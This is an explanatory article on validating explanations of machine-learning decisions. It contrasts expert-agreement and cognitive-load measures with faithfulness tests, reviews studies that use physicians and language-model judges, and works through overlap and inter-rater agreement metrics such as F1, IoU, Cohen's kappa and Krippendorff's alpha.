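# Expert agreement and cognitive-load ratings as validation measures for explanations of machine-learning decisions

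## What an explanation of a model's decision can be validated for

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a chest X-ray into a diagnosis, a loan application into a credit score, or a film review into the label "negative". Researchers commonly call the output for a single case the model's decision, even when a person makes the final choice. A deep neural network calculates its output using millions of learned numbers, and neither the developer nor the user can tell why it produced that output just by inspecting those numbers. An explanation is any account of why the model gave a particular output.

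Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining models' decisions. These methods need validation because an explanation can be inaccurate or fail to help anyone. Developers often rely on evidence that experts agree with an explanation and that people find it easy to follow. Both kinds of evidence are worth having, but an explanation can meet both standards and still describe inaccurately what the model did.

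### The main forms of explanation

Most methods explain one decision at a time rather than the model as a whole. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found this in 64 per cent of the papers it reviewed that introduced an explanation method. It sorted explanations into 14 categories, but four forms are enough to follow most of the work on validation.

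Highlighted words are the simplest kind of explanation. For example, a model labels a film review "negative", and the explanation marks the words "dull" and "far too long". The marked words form a rationale, the part of an input that a person or a method selects as the reason for a decision. Because the term covers both selections, it is natural to compare the person's with the method's.

Feature scores, generally called feature attributions, attach a number to each part of the input. For a model that predicts heart disease from a patient's record, the explanation might give blood pressure a score of 0.4, cholesterol 0.3 and age 0.1. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes such an explanation as a vector *e*, typically with one entry per input feature, where *e*<sub>j</sub> indicates how relevant feature *j* was to the prediction. Entries can be positive or negative.

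A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap. If a model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, the map might show one region of the left lung in red and the rest of the image in blue.

Language models have made explanations in prose easy to produce. For example, a model that advises against combining two medicines may add that both thin the blood. The model may write its reasons together with its answer, or a separate component may write them afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that when such a component has learned from explanations written by people, its text tends to be convincing but is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its output.

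Other forms of explanation include the counterfactual, for example that a rejected applicant would have received the loan if their income had been 10,000 higher. In medicine, feature attributions are the most common form. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found them in 58 of 82 user studies, and purely textual explanations in ten. Its literature search dates from May 2024, so the count predates the language models now in use.

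### Four claims that a validation may make

A developer who reports that an explanation "has been validated" may be making any of four claims. Each calls for its own measure.

| Claim | Measure usually offered | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find the explanation reasonable | Expert agreement: overlap with what specialists marked, or specialists' ratings | Specialists' opinions |
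| People follow it easily | Cognitive-load questionnaires, readability scores, time to understand | Readers, or the surface of the text |
| It reflects what the model did | Tests that alter the input or the model and record what changes | The model's behaviour |
| It helps people decide | Accuracy or speed on the task, with and without the explanation | Users doing the task |

For the pneumonia heatmap, each of these measures requires a different procedure. To test whether experts find the map reasonable, a developer asks radiologists to outline the diseased area and calculates how much of the red region falls inside the outline. A questionnaire on mental effort or a timed task can measure how easy the map is to follow. To test whether the map reflects what the model did, the developer can blank out the red region and run the image through the model again. If the output hardly changes, the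 region probably mattered less than the map suggests. A reading study, in which radiologists diagnose cases with and without the map, can test whether it helps.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Nauta and colleagues cite a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. A heatmap that highlights the snow scores badly on agreement because it overlaps poorly with the outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting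 has nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

The order in which a validation tests claims can also matter. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends checking first that explanations stay stable under small changes to the input, then that they match expert annotations, then that they reflect the model, and only then that they help clinicians. This order saves money because only methods that pass the earlier checks go on to a study with clinicians. However, it can also exclude accurate methods. The paper gives the example of a classifier that relies on patient information printed in the background of a scan, and an explanation that correctly reveals this. If the sequence were followed strictly, a method that produced such explanations would fail the comparison with experts before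 anyone had tested whether it was accurate. Running the two checks side by side avoids this problem, and the paper does advise evaluating them independently.

These claims are especially easy to confuse when the explanation is written in prose. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), human raters commonly score such texts on fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness. Fluency and clarity affect how easily people follow the text, while factual correctness concerns its subject matter. An explanation may correctly state that two medicines thin the blood even though that fact played no part in the model's advice. An average of all seven scores would therefore be hard to interpret as support for any one claim.

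### Plausibility and faithfulness

The literature distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches their own reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the distinction its usual form and warned that many authors conflated the two properties or never named the one they were measuring. To illustrate the danger, they described a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but inaccurate explanation of it. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model.

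Expert agreement measures plausibility, either broadly, by having people judge how reasonable an explanation is, or narrowly, by having software compare it with rationales that people marked earlier. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) draws this distinction and notes that the narrow form is more common because it is cheaper. The two forms can disagree. For example, a radiologist might accept a heatmap that misses the annotated outline by some distance. Neither form measures faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment is unsuitable for measuring it.

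Papers use different names for the same properties, so anyone judging a validation needs to check the procedure rather than rely on the label. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models, gives "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility. Other terms used for faithfulness include "truthfulness" and "descriptive accuracy".

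Of these words, "fidelity" is the most likely to mislead. Lago and colleagues, like Dembinsky and colleagues, use it as a synonym for faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues use it only for how often a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original, which is a weaker property. A decision tree might reproduce 95 per cent of a neural network's outputs while computing them differently, and Nauta and colleagues stress that this kind of fidelity does not establish correctness. Readers therefore need to know what the developer compared before they can interpret a report of "95 per cent fidelity".

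### An early division of evaluations

Many later reviews start from a division of evaluations that predates most of this vocabulary. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that researchers were relying on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, or students using a system that gives homework hints and then sitting a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to use a demanding baseline, namely how well explanations written by people help others with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, an ability now often called simulatability.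 Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this kind most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the proxy was a good one.

This scheme sorts studies by who takes part and how realistic the task is, not by what they claim to show. Asking people to choose the more attractive of two explanations tests plausibility, while asking them to predict the model's output tests something closer to an understanding of the model, yet both count as human-grounded. Nauta and colleagues class comparison with stored expert annotations as functionally-grounded because nobody has to recruit participants, but it still measures agreement with human opinion, so automating the score does not make it a measure of faithfulness.

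### How common agreement measures are

The most widely cited count comes from Nauta and colleagues, who identified 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One third of these papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, while 181 (58 per cent) included a quantitative evaluation. Drawing on the review, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of those 181 papers (37.6 per cent) used plausibility, more than any of the other eleven criteria. The review itself, however, names both coherence and output-completeness (whether the explanation contains enough to account for the model's output) as the most frequently evaluated properties, followed by correctness.

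Plausibility was the most common criterion, but 113 of the 181 papers did not measure it, and most of the 68 that did may not have consulted an expert. Only 22 per cent of the 312 papers ran a user study, and 23 per cent of those studies involved domain experts, or about 16 papers. Many of the agreement scores probably rest on annotations that already existed in public datasets.

No later review appears to have repeated this count in the same form, and *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, still cites Nauta and colleagues for its figure on anecdotal evidence. In the closest later review, Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose ways of measuring explanation quality without user studies, and grouped the measures into 41 types. The largest type, with 119 publications, was comparison with a reference explanation. On the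 review's companion website, the German research centre DFKI lists 69 of these under human annotations, which bear on plausibility, and 50 under synthetic data built so that the correct explanation is known in advance, which bear on faithfulness. Of the 41 types, 18 target faithfulness and 12 target plausibility. Researchers therefore have tools for testing faithfulness, whether or not they report such tests.

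Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people vary with the method of counting. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports 0.7 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the conference papers. It covers a much wider literature, and it searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so it will have missed studies that mention their participants only in the body. The true share may well be higher than 0.7 per cent, but it is unlikely to be high.

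Medical research relies more on experts. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, found that 104 of 193 studies validated their explanations primarily through feedback from doctors, radiologists or other clinicians. Another ten used performance metrics or comparisons between models, and most of those metrics measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations.

The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues comes closest to counting studies by the claim they tested. Of its 82 user studies, 25 examined whether the explanation contained what users expected to see, 20 examined cognitive load, 12 speed and 23 performance on the task. Only one examined whether the explanation was correct with respect to the model's reasoning. This gap is partly because the review covered only user studies, which leaves out most faithfulness tests because they need no participants.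 But reviews without that restriction also found few faithfulness tests. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, four of 32 studies evaluated the explanation itself quantitatively, and not all of those four tested faithfulness. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* records clinician or expert review of the explanations in 28 studies, close to half of its sample. Eight studies reported a quantitative evaluation, but none of these met the review's definition of a formal faithfulness test.

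## Collecting expert judgments of explanations

Experts can mark their own reasons for a decision before they see the explanation, or they can rate the explanation directly. Both procedures measure plausibility, but they differ in how much effort they take and how easily they can influence the answers.

### Marking reasons and rating explanations

Marking the reasons for a decision takes a long time. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets with human rationales into a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing methods. For one dataset, they paid four medical professionals to mark all the evidence for a treatment's effect in 125 articles on clinical trials. Each article took an average of 31 minutes and cost $13. For another, crowd workers spent 21 minutes on each Wikipedia passage, much longer than expected, so their hourly pay was lower than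 intended. A timed pilot would have caught this. Once the marks are made, however, developers can reuse them to score any number of explanation methods.

Some developers save money by reusing annotations made for another purpose, such as boxes drawn around objects in images. DFKI counts both these and rationales that people marked on request as human annotations. But reused annotations are weaker evidence of an expert's reasons. For example, an outline of a tumour shows where the tumour is, but the radiologist may have called it malignant because of one part of its edge.

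Rating suits explanations, such as prose, that are hard to compare with marks. But each rating applies only to the explanation the expert saw, so a developer who changes the method needs new ratings. Rating also takes time. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) needed about an hour and a half from each of eight physicians to cover ten cases.

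The larger problem with rating is anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to the starting point a person is given. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over the lower left lung will look there first and may well find something to justify it, but might have marked a different region on the bare image. A good rating therefore doesn't show that the expert would have given the same explanation independently, only that the expert was willing to accept it.

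Anchoring can also affect a procedure that looks like marking. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model drafted the rationales and two people then verified them. On sentences from film reviews, their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The paper attributes this agreement to obvious words such as "excellent" and "terrible". But both people started from the same draft, which may also have made their answers more similar, and the score does not distinguish the two effects.

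A developer who can collect both kinds of judgment should do so, starting with marking. Liedeker and colleagues asked each physician for a diagnosis and a short explanation of it before showing any generated explanation. This records what the expert thought beforehand, although it does not remove anchoring from the later ratings.

### Choosing the raters

Researchers differ widely in whom they count as an expert. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, required at least five years of experience in crash analysis and recruited from universities, a state transport department and consulting firms. DeYoung and colleagues accepted medical professionals who had passed a pilot of three documents. A validation study should state its criteria, because agreement with one group of experts is weak evidence of agreement with another.

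Expertise in the subject also doesn't imply knowledge of the model. The physicians in the study by Liedeker and colleagues rated their experience of diagnosing seizures at 4 out of 5 on average, and their experience of artificial intelligence at 1.7. They were well qualified to judge whether a reason was medically sound, but not whether the model had used it.

Because experts are expensive, many studies assign only one to each case. DeYoung and colleagues did so for the clinical-trial articles, reasoning that people with so much expertise would probably agree. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) similarly assumes that its rationales for cancer diagnoses were all highly plausible because subject-matter experts had produced them. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), which is about assigning standard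 diagnosis codes to medical records, a second annotator checked only 13 samples.

Recent evidence suggests that experts can't be assumed to agree. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared pairs of explanations for 50 clinical episodes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance level), was 0.04 for the clinical concept, 0.18 for actionability and −0.06 for faithfulness. Agreement was low partly because some specialists called ties more readily than others. When two specialists both picked a side on the concept question, they agreed 68 per cent of the time, with a range of 50 to 87 per cent across pairs of specialists. Piloting instructions on when to call a tie might have removed some of this disagreement.

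With a single rater, a developer cannot tell whether an explanation departs from expert opinion in general or only from that expert's opinion. Two raters per case show where experts disagree, and a third allows a majority. If the budget cannot cover several raters for every case, using them for a subset is still useful, provided the subset is much larger than 13 samples.

### Blinding and sampling

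Blinding means withholding information that could sway a rater. Experts who are marking their own reasons should see neither the explanation nor the model's output. Experts who rate explanations need to see the output being explained, but they do not need to know which method produced the explanation or what other raters thought. They also should not learn in advance whether the output was correct, because people are likely to rate the reasons for an answer lower if they know it is wrong. Presenting the explanations in random order also helps, since experts may become stricter or more tired as they go on.

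The choice of cases affects the result at least as much. DFKI repeats a recommendation to evaluate only cases in which the model's prediction was correct and confident, so that prediction errors do not count against the explanation. This is reasonable when a developer compares explanations with experts' marks, because an expert's marks showing evidence of pneumonia cannot be used to judge an explanation of why the model classified the lung as healthy. A study of speech screening likewise sampled only correct predictions.

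Such a sample, however, contains no misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong predictions. These can do the most harm, by persuading a doctor to accept an error. A validation therefore needs wrong predictions, and random sampling may not supply enough of them. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, 50 random cases will include only two or three errors. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by drawing 40 social-media posts from four groups, covering right and wrong labels, each with right and wrong rationales. The developer should then report ratings for right and wrong predictions separately, because a high rating for an explanation of a wrong prediction is a warning that the explanation may mislead.

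The difficulty of the cases also matters. In eight of the ten cases used by Liedeker and colleagues, all the physicians agreed on the correct diagnosis, so the ratings provide little evidence about ambiguous cases, where doctors have more use for support. Some cases may also contain nothing to mark, as when annotators in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* found diagnosis codes with no supporting text in the record. Without an option to record this, annotators have to either leave a blank that looks like an oversight or mark something irrelevant.

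### Wording the question

An expert can normally judge whether an explanation gives a good reason for a decision, but not whether it gives the model's actual reason. Muscato and colleagues asked five annotators about both, showing them a post, the model's label and the highlighted words. For plausibility, they asked, "Do the highlighted spans make sense from a human perspective?" For faithfulness, they asked whether the highlights reflected what had probably influenced the prediction, and whether removing them would probably change it.

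The annotators could not run the model on the shortened post, so they were guessing at something the researchers could have checked by running it. On one post, a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, three of the five annotators scored faithfulness at 4 out of 5, one at 3 and one at 2. More annotators would have made the average of these guesses more stable, but it still would not have measured the model. A developer who reports that "experts rated the explanations as faithful" has in most cases collected a second plausibility score.

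Vague questions cause a similar problem. An expert asked "Is this explanation good?" may judge whether it is true, complete, clear or useful. Asking about each quality separately and publishing the exact wording is safer.

### A study of argument-style explanations

Liedeker and colleagues followed much of this advice, and their results show how much the answers depend on the question. Their physicians worked on cases in which a patient had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. The researchers turned the output of standard explanation methods into three types of short argument. The first type named two features that supported the diagnosis, the second described what would have had to be different for each of the other diagnoses, and the third gave grounds for ruling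 those diagnoses out.

The physicians rated each argument from 1 to 5 for comprehensibility, plausibility and completeness, and on whether they would rely on a similar one when discussing the case with a colleague. Comprehensibility was moderate to good for all three types of argument. The argument from supporting features scored highest for comprehensibility and plausibility, while completeness was moderate at most. Most physicians gave low scores for relying on a similar argument with a colleague, regardless of its type.

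In interviews afterwards, the physicians said that they had received no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model was. They also disliked seeing the same forms of argument in every case, however simple or difficult. In the explanations they had written themselves before the ratings, they most often called the case typical of the diagnosis, which none of the generated arguments did. Next most often, they ruled out other diagnoses, although they scored generated arguments of this type poorly. This suggests that they objected to how the system reasoned by exclusion. The ratings alone would have suggested that they disliked such reasoning in general.

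The way the explanations were prepared limits what can be concluded from the plausibility scores. The researchers identified the supporting features with LIME, which alters the input and measures how the output changes. If the top features were not on a list that medical experts had drawn up for that diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential features that were. The physicians therefore never saw the cases in which the model relied on something medically odd. These replacements probably raised the plausibility scores, and they made the explanations less faithful to the model.

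### Agreement with the decision

People can easily mistake agreement with a model's decision for agreement with its explanation. Bhagat and colleagues studied models that classify police reports of road crashes in Iowa by whether the crash was related to an intersection. Four experts classified about 50 reports, and the researchers compared their answers with those of five specialised models and four general language models.

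| Model | Accuracy against coded labels | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT sentence embeddings | 83.0% | 0.41 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81.4% | 0.67 |
| BERT zero-shot classifier | 58.4% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus | 79.0% | 0.81 |

The most accurate model agreed least with the experts, and Bhagat and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough for work that affects safety. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a coded field in the crash report, though, and the experts themselves matched that field only 49 to 67 per cent of the time. The most accurate models may simply have learned the habits of whoever filled in the form. The sample is also small. The top two models in the table agreed with the experts on 82 and 90 per cent of reports, a difference of about four reports. The paper also gives four different values for agreement among the experts,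 from 0.20 to 0.58, so it is unclear how much agreement to expect from a model.

The more important limit for validating explanations is that the experts classified crashes and rated their confidence, but did not systematically mark or rate reasons. The researchers inferred shared reasoning from feature attributions. In one report, a car slowing for a turn was struck from behind and pushed into the intersection. All the experts classified the crash as unrelated to the intersection, because the impact came before the car entered it. The most accurate model classified it differently, with 37 per cent of the weight of its decision on the word "intersection". The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the same classification as the experts and put more weight on the phrase "pushing it into". This suggests that the experts and the model relied on the same words, but only marks from the experts could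 show that they did.

People who reach the same decision often have different reasons for it. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked the same annotators to judge whether a statement followed from a caption and, later, from the photograph that the caption described. They then compared 850 pairs of written reasons, all from items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted. In 391 pairs, the annotator kept the same label and the reasons could be compared; the reasons differed in 157 of these (40 per cent). Some change was expected because the evidence had changed, but the labels alone would not have shown any of it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) adds that annotators who reason in the same way are likely to choose the same label, but that choosing the same label is weaker evidence that they reason in the same way. A developer who wants to claim that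 experts agree with an explanation therefore has to ask them about the explanation as well as the decision.

### Variation and gaps in human rationales

Comparing an explanation with the reasons annotators marked treats those marks as a standard, and early work gave some support for this. DeYoung and colleagues reported kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for agreement on rationales in the six datasets where they measured it. In three of the six, however, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which inflates the agreement.

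They also distinguished a sufficient rationale, which contains enough evidence to support the decision, from a comprehensive one, which contains all of it. In film reviews, the original annotators had marked 7 to 9 per cent of the text, while annotators who had to mark everything relevant marked 19 per cent. An explanation scored against a merely sufficient rationale will be penalized for pointing to valid evidence outside it. The instructions should therefore state whether experts are to mark enough evidence or all of it.

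Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied tests to human rationales that others use on a model's rationales. For six datasets, they ran models on only the words annotators had marked, and then on the text without those words. If the marked words were what a model needed, its output should hold in the first test and change in the second, but often this did not happen. Some failures came from the annotators. One rationale for a claim about an album left out the album's title, and another marked only one of two personal attacks in a comment. Other failures came from models that had not learned the intended rule. In five of the six datasets, the marked words alone preserved the most accurate model's output less well than the outputs of much simpler models. Carton and colleagues cautioned against using human rationales as an unquestioned gold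 standard, because sound human reasons may still be a poor description of what a model needs.

Newer studies have found the same gaps in medicine. In *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), two of its authors reviewed model-selected evidence for diagnosis codes that did not match the annotators' marks. About half of it matched the annotated evidence in meaning. This proportion is rough because the reviewers had only basic medical knowledge and saw the selected words without their context. Even so, counting every mismatch as an error would have considerably underrated these models.

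Annotators also differ in ways that better instructions may not remove. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the words that three annotators highlighted in an English hate-speech dataset. Alpha was 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) attributes part of such variation to annotators' consistent personal tendencies, not only to ambiguous items. In a panel of three, one member's habits can therefore affect reference answers across the whole dataset.

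A majority vote discards minority judgments, so if only one of three experts marks a word, the vote treats it as irrelevant, just like a word that nobody marked. Muscato and colleagues compare this with "soft" rationales, which give each word a score based on how many annotators chose it. A developer who stores each expert's marks separately can calculate either version later and check whether an explanation agrees with one school of thought among the experts but not another.

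### Language models as stand-in raters

Because experts are scarce, developers increasingly ask language models to judge explanations. Bhagat and colleagues recommend them as a cheap intermediary for validation, although their evidence concerns decisions rather than explanations. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test. Its system, XstrAI, turns the feature scores behind a prediction of diabetes or stroke into a short text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. For each audience in each of 208 cases, three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ranked 14 versions of the text from XstrAI and rival systems. None of the judges came from the same family as the models that wrote the texts, a sensible precaution because language models tend to favour their own writing.

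The judges agreed closely on the texts for patients (alpha 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the disease) and data scientists (0.86 to 0.90), but much less on those for clinicians (0.34 and 0.45). Musicco and colleagues attribute the low figures to the range of acceptable clinical styles. The judges may also have lacked knowledge of what clinicians need. Agreement scores cannot be used to tell which cause is responsible. High agreement is also hard to interpret, because models trained on similar material may share the same preferences and mistakes.

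Only people from the intended audiences could have settled the matter, and the human part of the study was not designed to do so. Fifteen people, five for each audience, each rated six texts on a five-point scale. Clinicians gave the highest ratings, 4.7 for understandability and 4.1 for trust. Lay readers standing in for patients gave 4.2 and 3.0, and data scientists gave 3.9 and 3.3. All the texts came from XstrAI, so the ratings cannot show whether people would have ranked the 14 versions as the judges did. The judges agreed least about the texts for clinicians, the most positive group, so close agreement between judges does not indicate an enthusiastic audience.

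The judges' preferences were also a poor guide to accuracy. They ranked XstrAI's patient texts first, but an automatic check found that these texts correctly stated whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the system in second place. The plainer wording of the patient texts may explain some of the gap, since it could have made the direction of a feature's influence harder for the software to extract.

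*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* directly compared a model judge with experts by having the four specialists repeat comparisons that a language model had already made. Agreement between the model and the specialists was close to chance on all three questions, with average kappas between −0.03 and 0.08. The specialists agreed with one another hardly any better, so their answers on individual cases could not validate the model's. For the same reason, the result does not show that the model was a worse judge than a fifth specialist would have been. Developers should check a model judge against cases on which experts agree reasonably well before relying on it for other cases.

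## Calculating agreement and judging whether it is high

Experts' marks and ratings can be used to calculate both expert agreement, which is how closely the explanation matches the experts' judgments, and inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the experts' judgments match each other. Papers often call both "agreement", and neither has a fixed value that counts as high.

### Overlap between marked words

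Suppose a doctor reads a 40-word note about a patient with suspected pneumonia and marks six words as reasons for the diagnosis: "fever", "productive", "cough", "crackles", "left" and "base". Explanation A highlights "fever", "cough", "crackles", "base" and "Tuesday", so four of its five words match the doctor's. Explanation B highlights "cough" and four words about the ward and the bed, so only one of its five words matches.

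| Measure | Calculation | A | B | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Matching words ÷ words in the explanation | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/5 = 0.20 | Leaving out words the expert did not mark |
| Recall | Matching words ÷ words the expert marked | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/6 = 0.17 | Finding everything the expert marked |
| F1 | 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the explanation + words the expert marked) | 8/11 = 0.73 | 2/11 = 0.18 | High precision and high recall together |
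| Intersection over union (IoU) | Matching words ÷ words that either one marked | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1/10 = 0.10 | The same as F1, on a stricter scale |

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate. An explanation that highlights only "fever" has perfect precision but an F1 score of 0.29, and one that highlights the whole note has perfect recall but an F1 of 0.26. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. IoU ranks two explanations of the same case in the same order as F1, but it is lower for any partial match. An IoU of 0.57 in one paper may therefore indicate as good a match as an F1 of 0.73 in another.

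None of these measures counts the words that both the doctor and the explanation left unmarked. If a developer included them, A would agree with the doctor on 37 of the 40 words (93 per cent) and B on 31 (78 per cent). An explanation that highlighted nothing would agree on 34 (85 per cent) and so score higher than B.

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use F1 to compare explanations with human rationales in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for models that work on networks of linked items. They argue against calling the score "accuracy" because it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. To test whether the model used explanation A's four matching words, a developer would have to erase them and run the model again.

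Requiring an exact match is too strict for longer passages, since an expert and an explanation may pick the same sentence but start a word apart. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage highlighted by the explanation as a match if its IoU with a passage marked by a person is above 0.5, and calculate F1 from the number of matches. Because this counts an overlap of 0.51 as a full match and one of 0.49 as no match, they also report scores for individual words.

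### Graded scores and heatmaps

Feature attributions score every word instead of selecting a few, so to calculate F1, a developer has to choose a cut-off above which a word counts as highlighted. The result depends on that choice. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require choosing a single cut-off. Software lowers the cut-off one word at a time and records precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve is large when the words the expert highlighted are among those with the highest scores.

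Suppose explanation A's five highlighted words are its top five, and the doctor's other two words rank 10th and 20th. If "Tuesday" ranks fifth, the AUPRC is 0.80. If it ranks first, the AUPRC falls to 0.59, although F1 for the five words is 0.73 either way. A random ranking of the note's words would score about 0.22 on average. That baseline rises with the share of the text the expert marks, so AUPRCs from different datasets are hard to compare.

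The same measures apply to pixels in images. IoU again needs a cut-off, to turn the heatmap into a region. The pointing game needs no cut-off because it uses only the highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies inside the expert's outline, the map counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of maps that are hits.

The pointing game and IoU can give conflicting results for the same image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, show a heatmap for fluid around the lungs that scores a hit even though its IoU with the reference outline is only 0.078. In another of their examples, a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682, but the point the radiologist chose as most representative falls outside the reference. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, recommend using both measures. The pointing game accepts a map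 that correctly picks out one part of an object, which IoU penalizes, but IoU is less sensitive to a stray bright pixel.

Attribution mass inside the expert's region is calculated from the whole heatmap, without a cut-off. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), which calls it the "energy-based pointing game", defines it as the sum of the scores inside the region divided by the sum over the whole image. The result is higher when a map concentrates its scores in the right place, but also when the region is large. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for this by dividing the result by the region's share of the image. A heatmap with 30 per cent of its mass in a region that covers 10 per cent of the image scores 3. If the region covers 30 per cent, the same mass scores 1, as it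 would if the scores were spread evenly. They used the whole chest as the region, but the correction works equally well for an expert's outline.

The choice of cases can change which method scores higher. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that divides an X-ray into patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. The individual patch results also serve as the explanation. The paper compares this classifier with a standard one explained by Grad-CAM++, a common heatmap method. On correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ had the higher average IoU, 0.238 against 0.168. When false alarms and missed findings were included, MedicalPatchNet had the higher average, 0.069 against 0.054. The scores fell because a false alarm has no diseased region for the map to overlap, so its IoU is always zero. Reports of average IoU should therefore state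 which cases are included.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which the raters gave the same answer. On a rating scale, the result depends heavily on how close two ratings must be to count as the same. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated an emergency-triage tool on 13 qualities using a six-point scale. Their ratings were identical 48.7 per cent of the time and within one point of each other 88.8 per cent of the time. Chance could account for much of the higher figure, because two people choosing at random from six points would be within one point 44 per cent of the time.

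Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement between two raters:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. The result is the raters' improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible.

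In the 40-word note, the two raters are the doctor and explanation A. The doctor marks 15 per cent of the words and A marks 12.5 per cent. By chance, both would mark a word 1.9 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.125) and both would leave it unmarked 74.4 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.875), so *p*<sub>e</sub> is about 0.76. A's observed agreement is 0.925, which gives a kappa of 0.68. The same calculation gives B a kappa of 0.05, so its 78 per cent agreement with the doctor is only slightly higher than chance would produce.

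Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and works with any number of raters. It can also handle missing ratings, which is useful when each expert has seen only some of the cases. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement expected between ratings paired at random, regardless of item. Alpha is 0 when the two are equal and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

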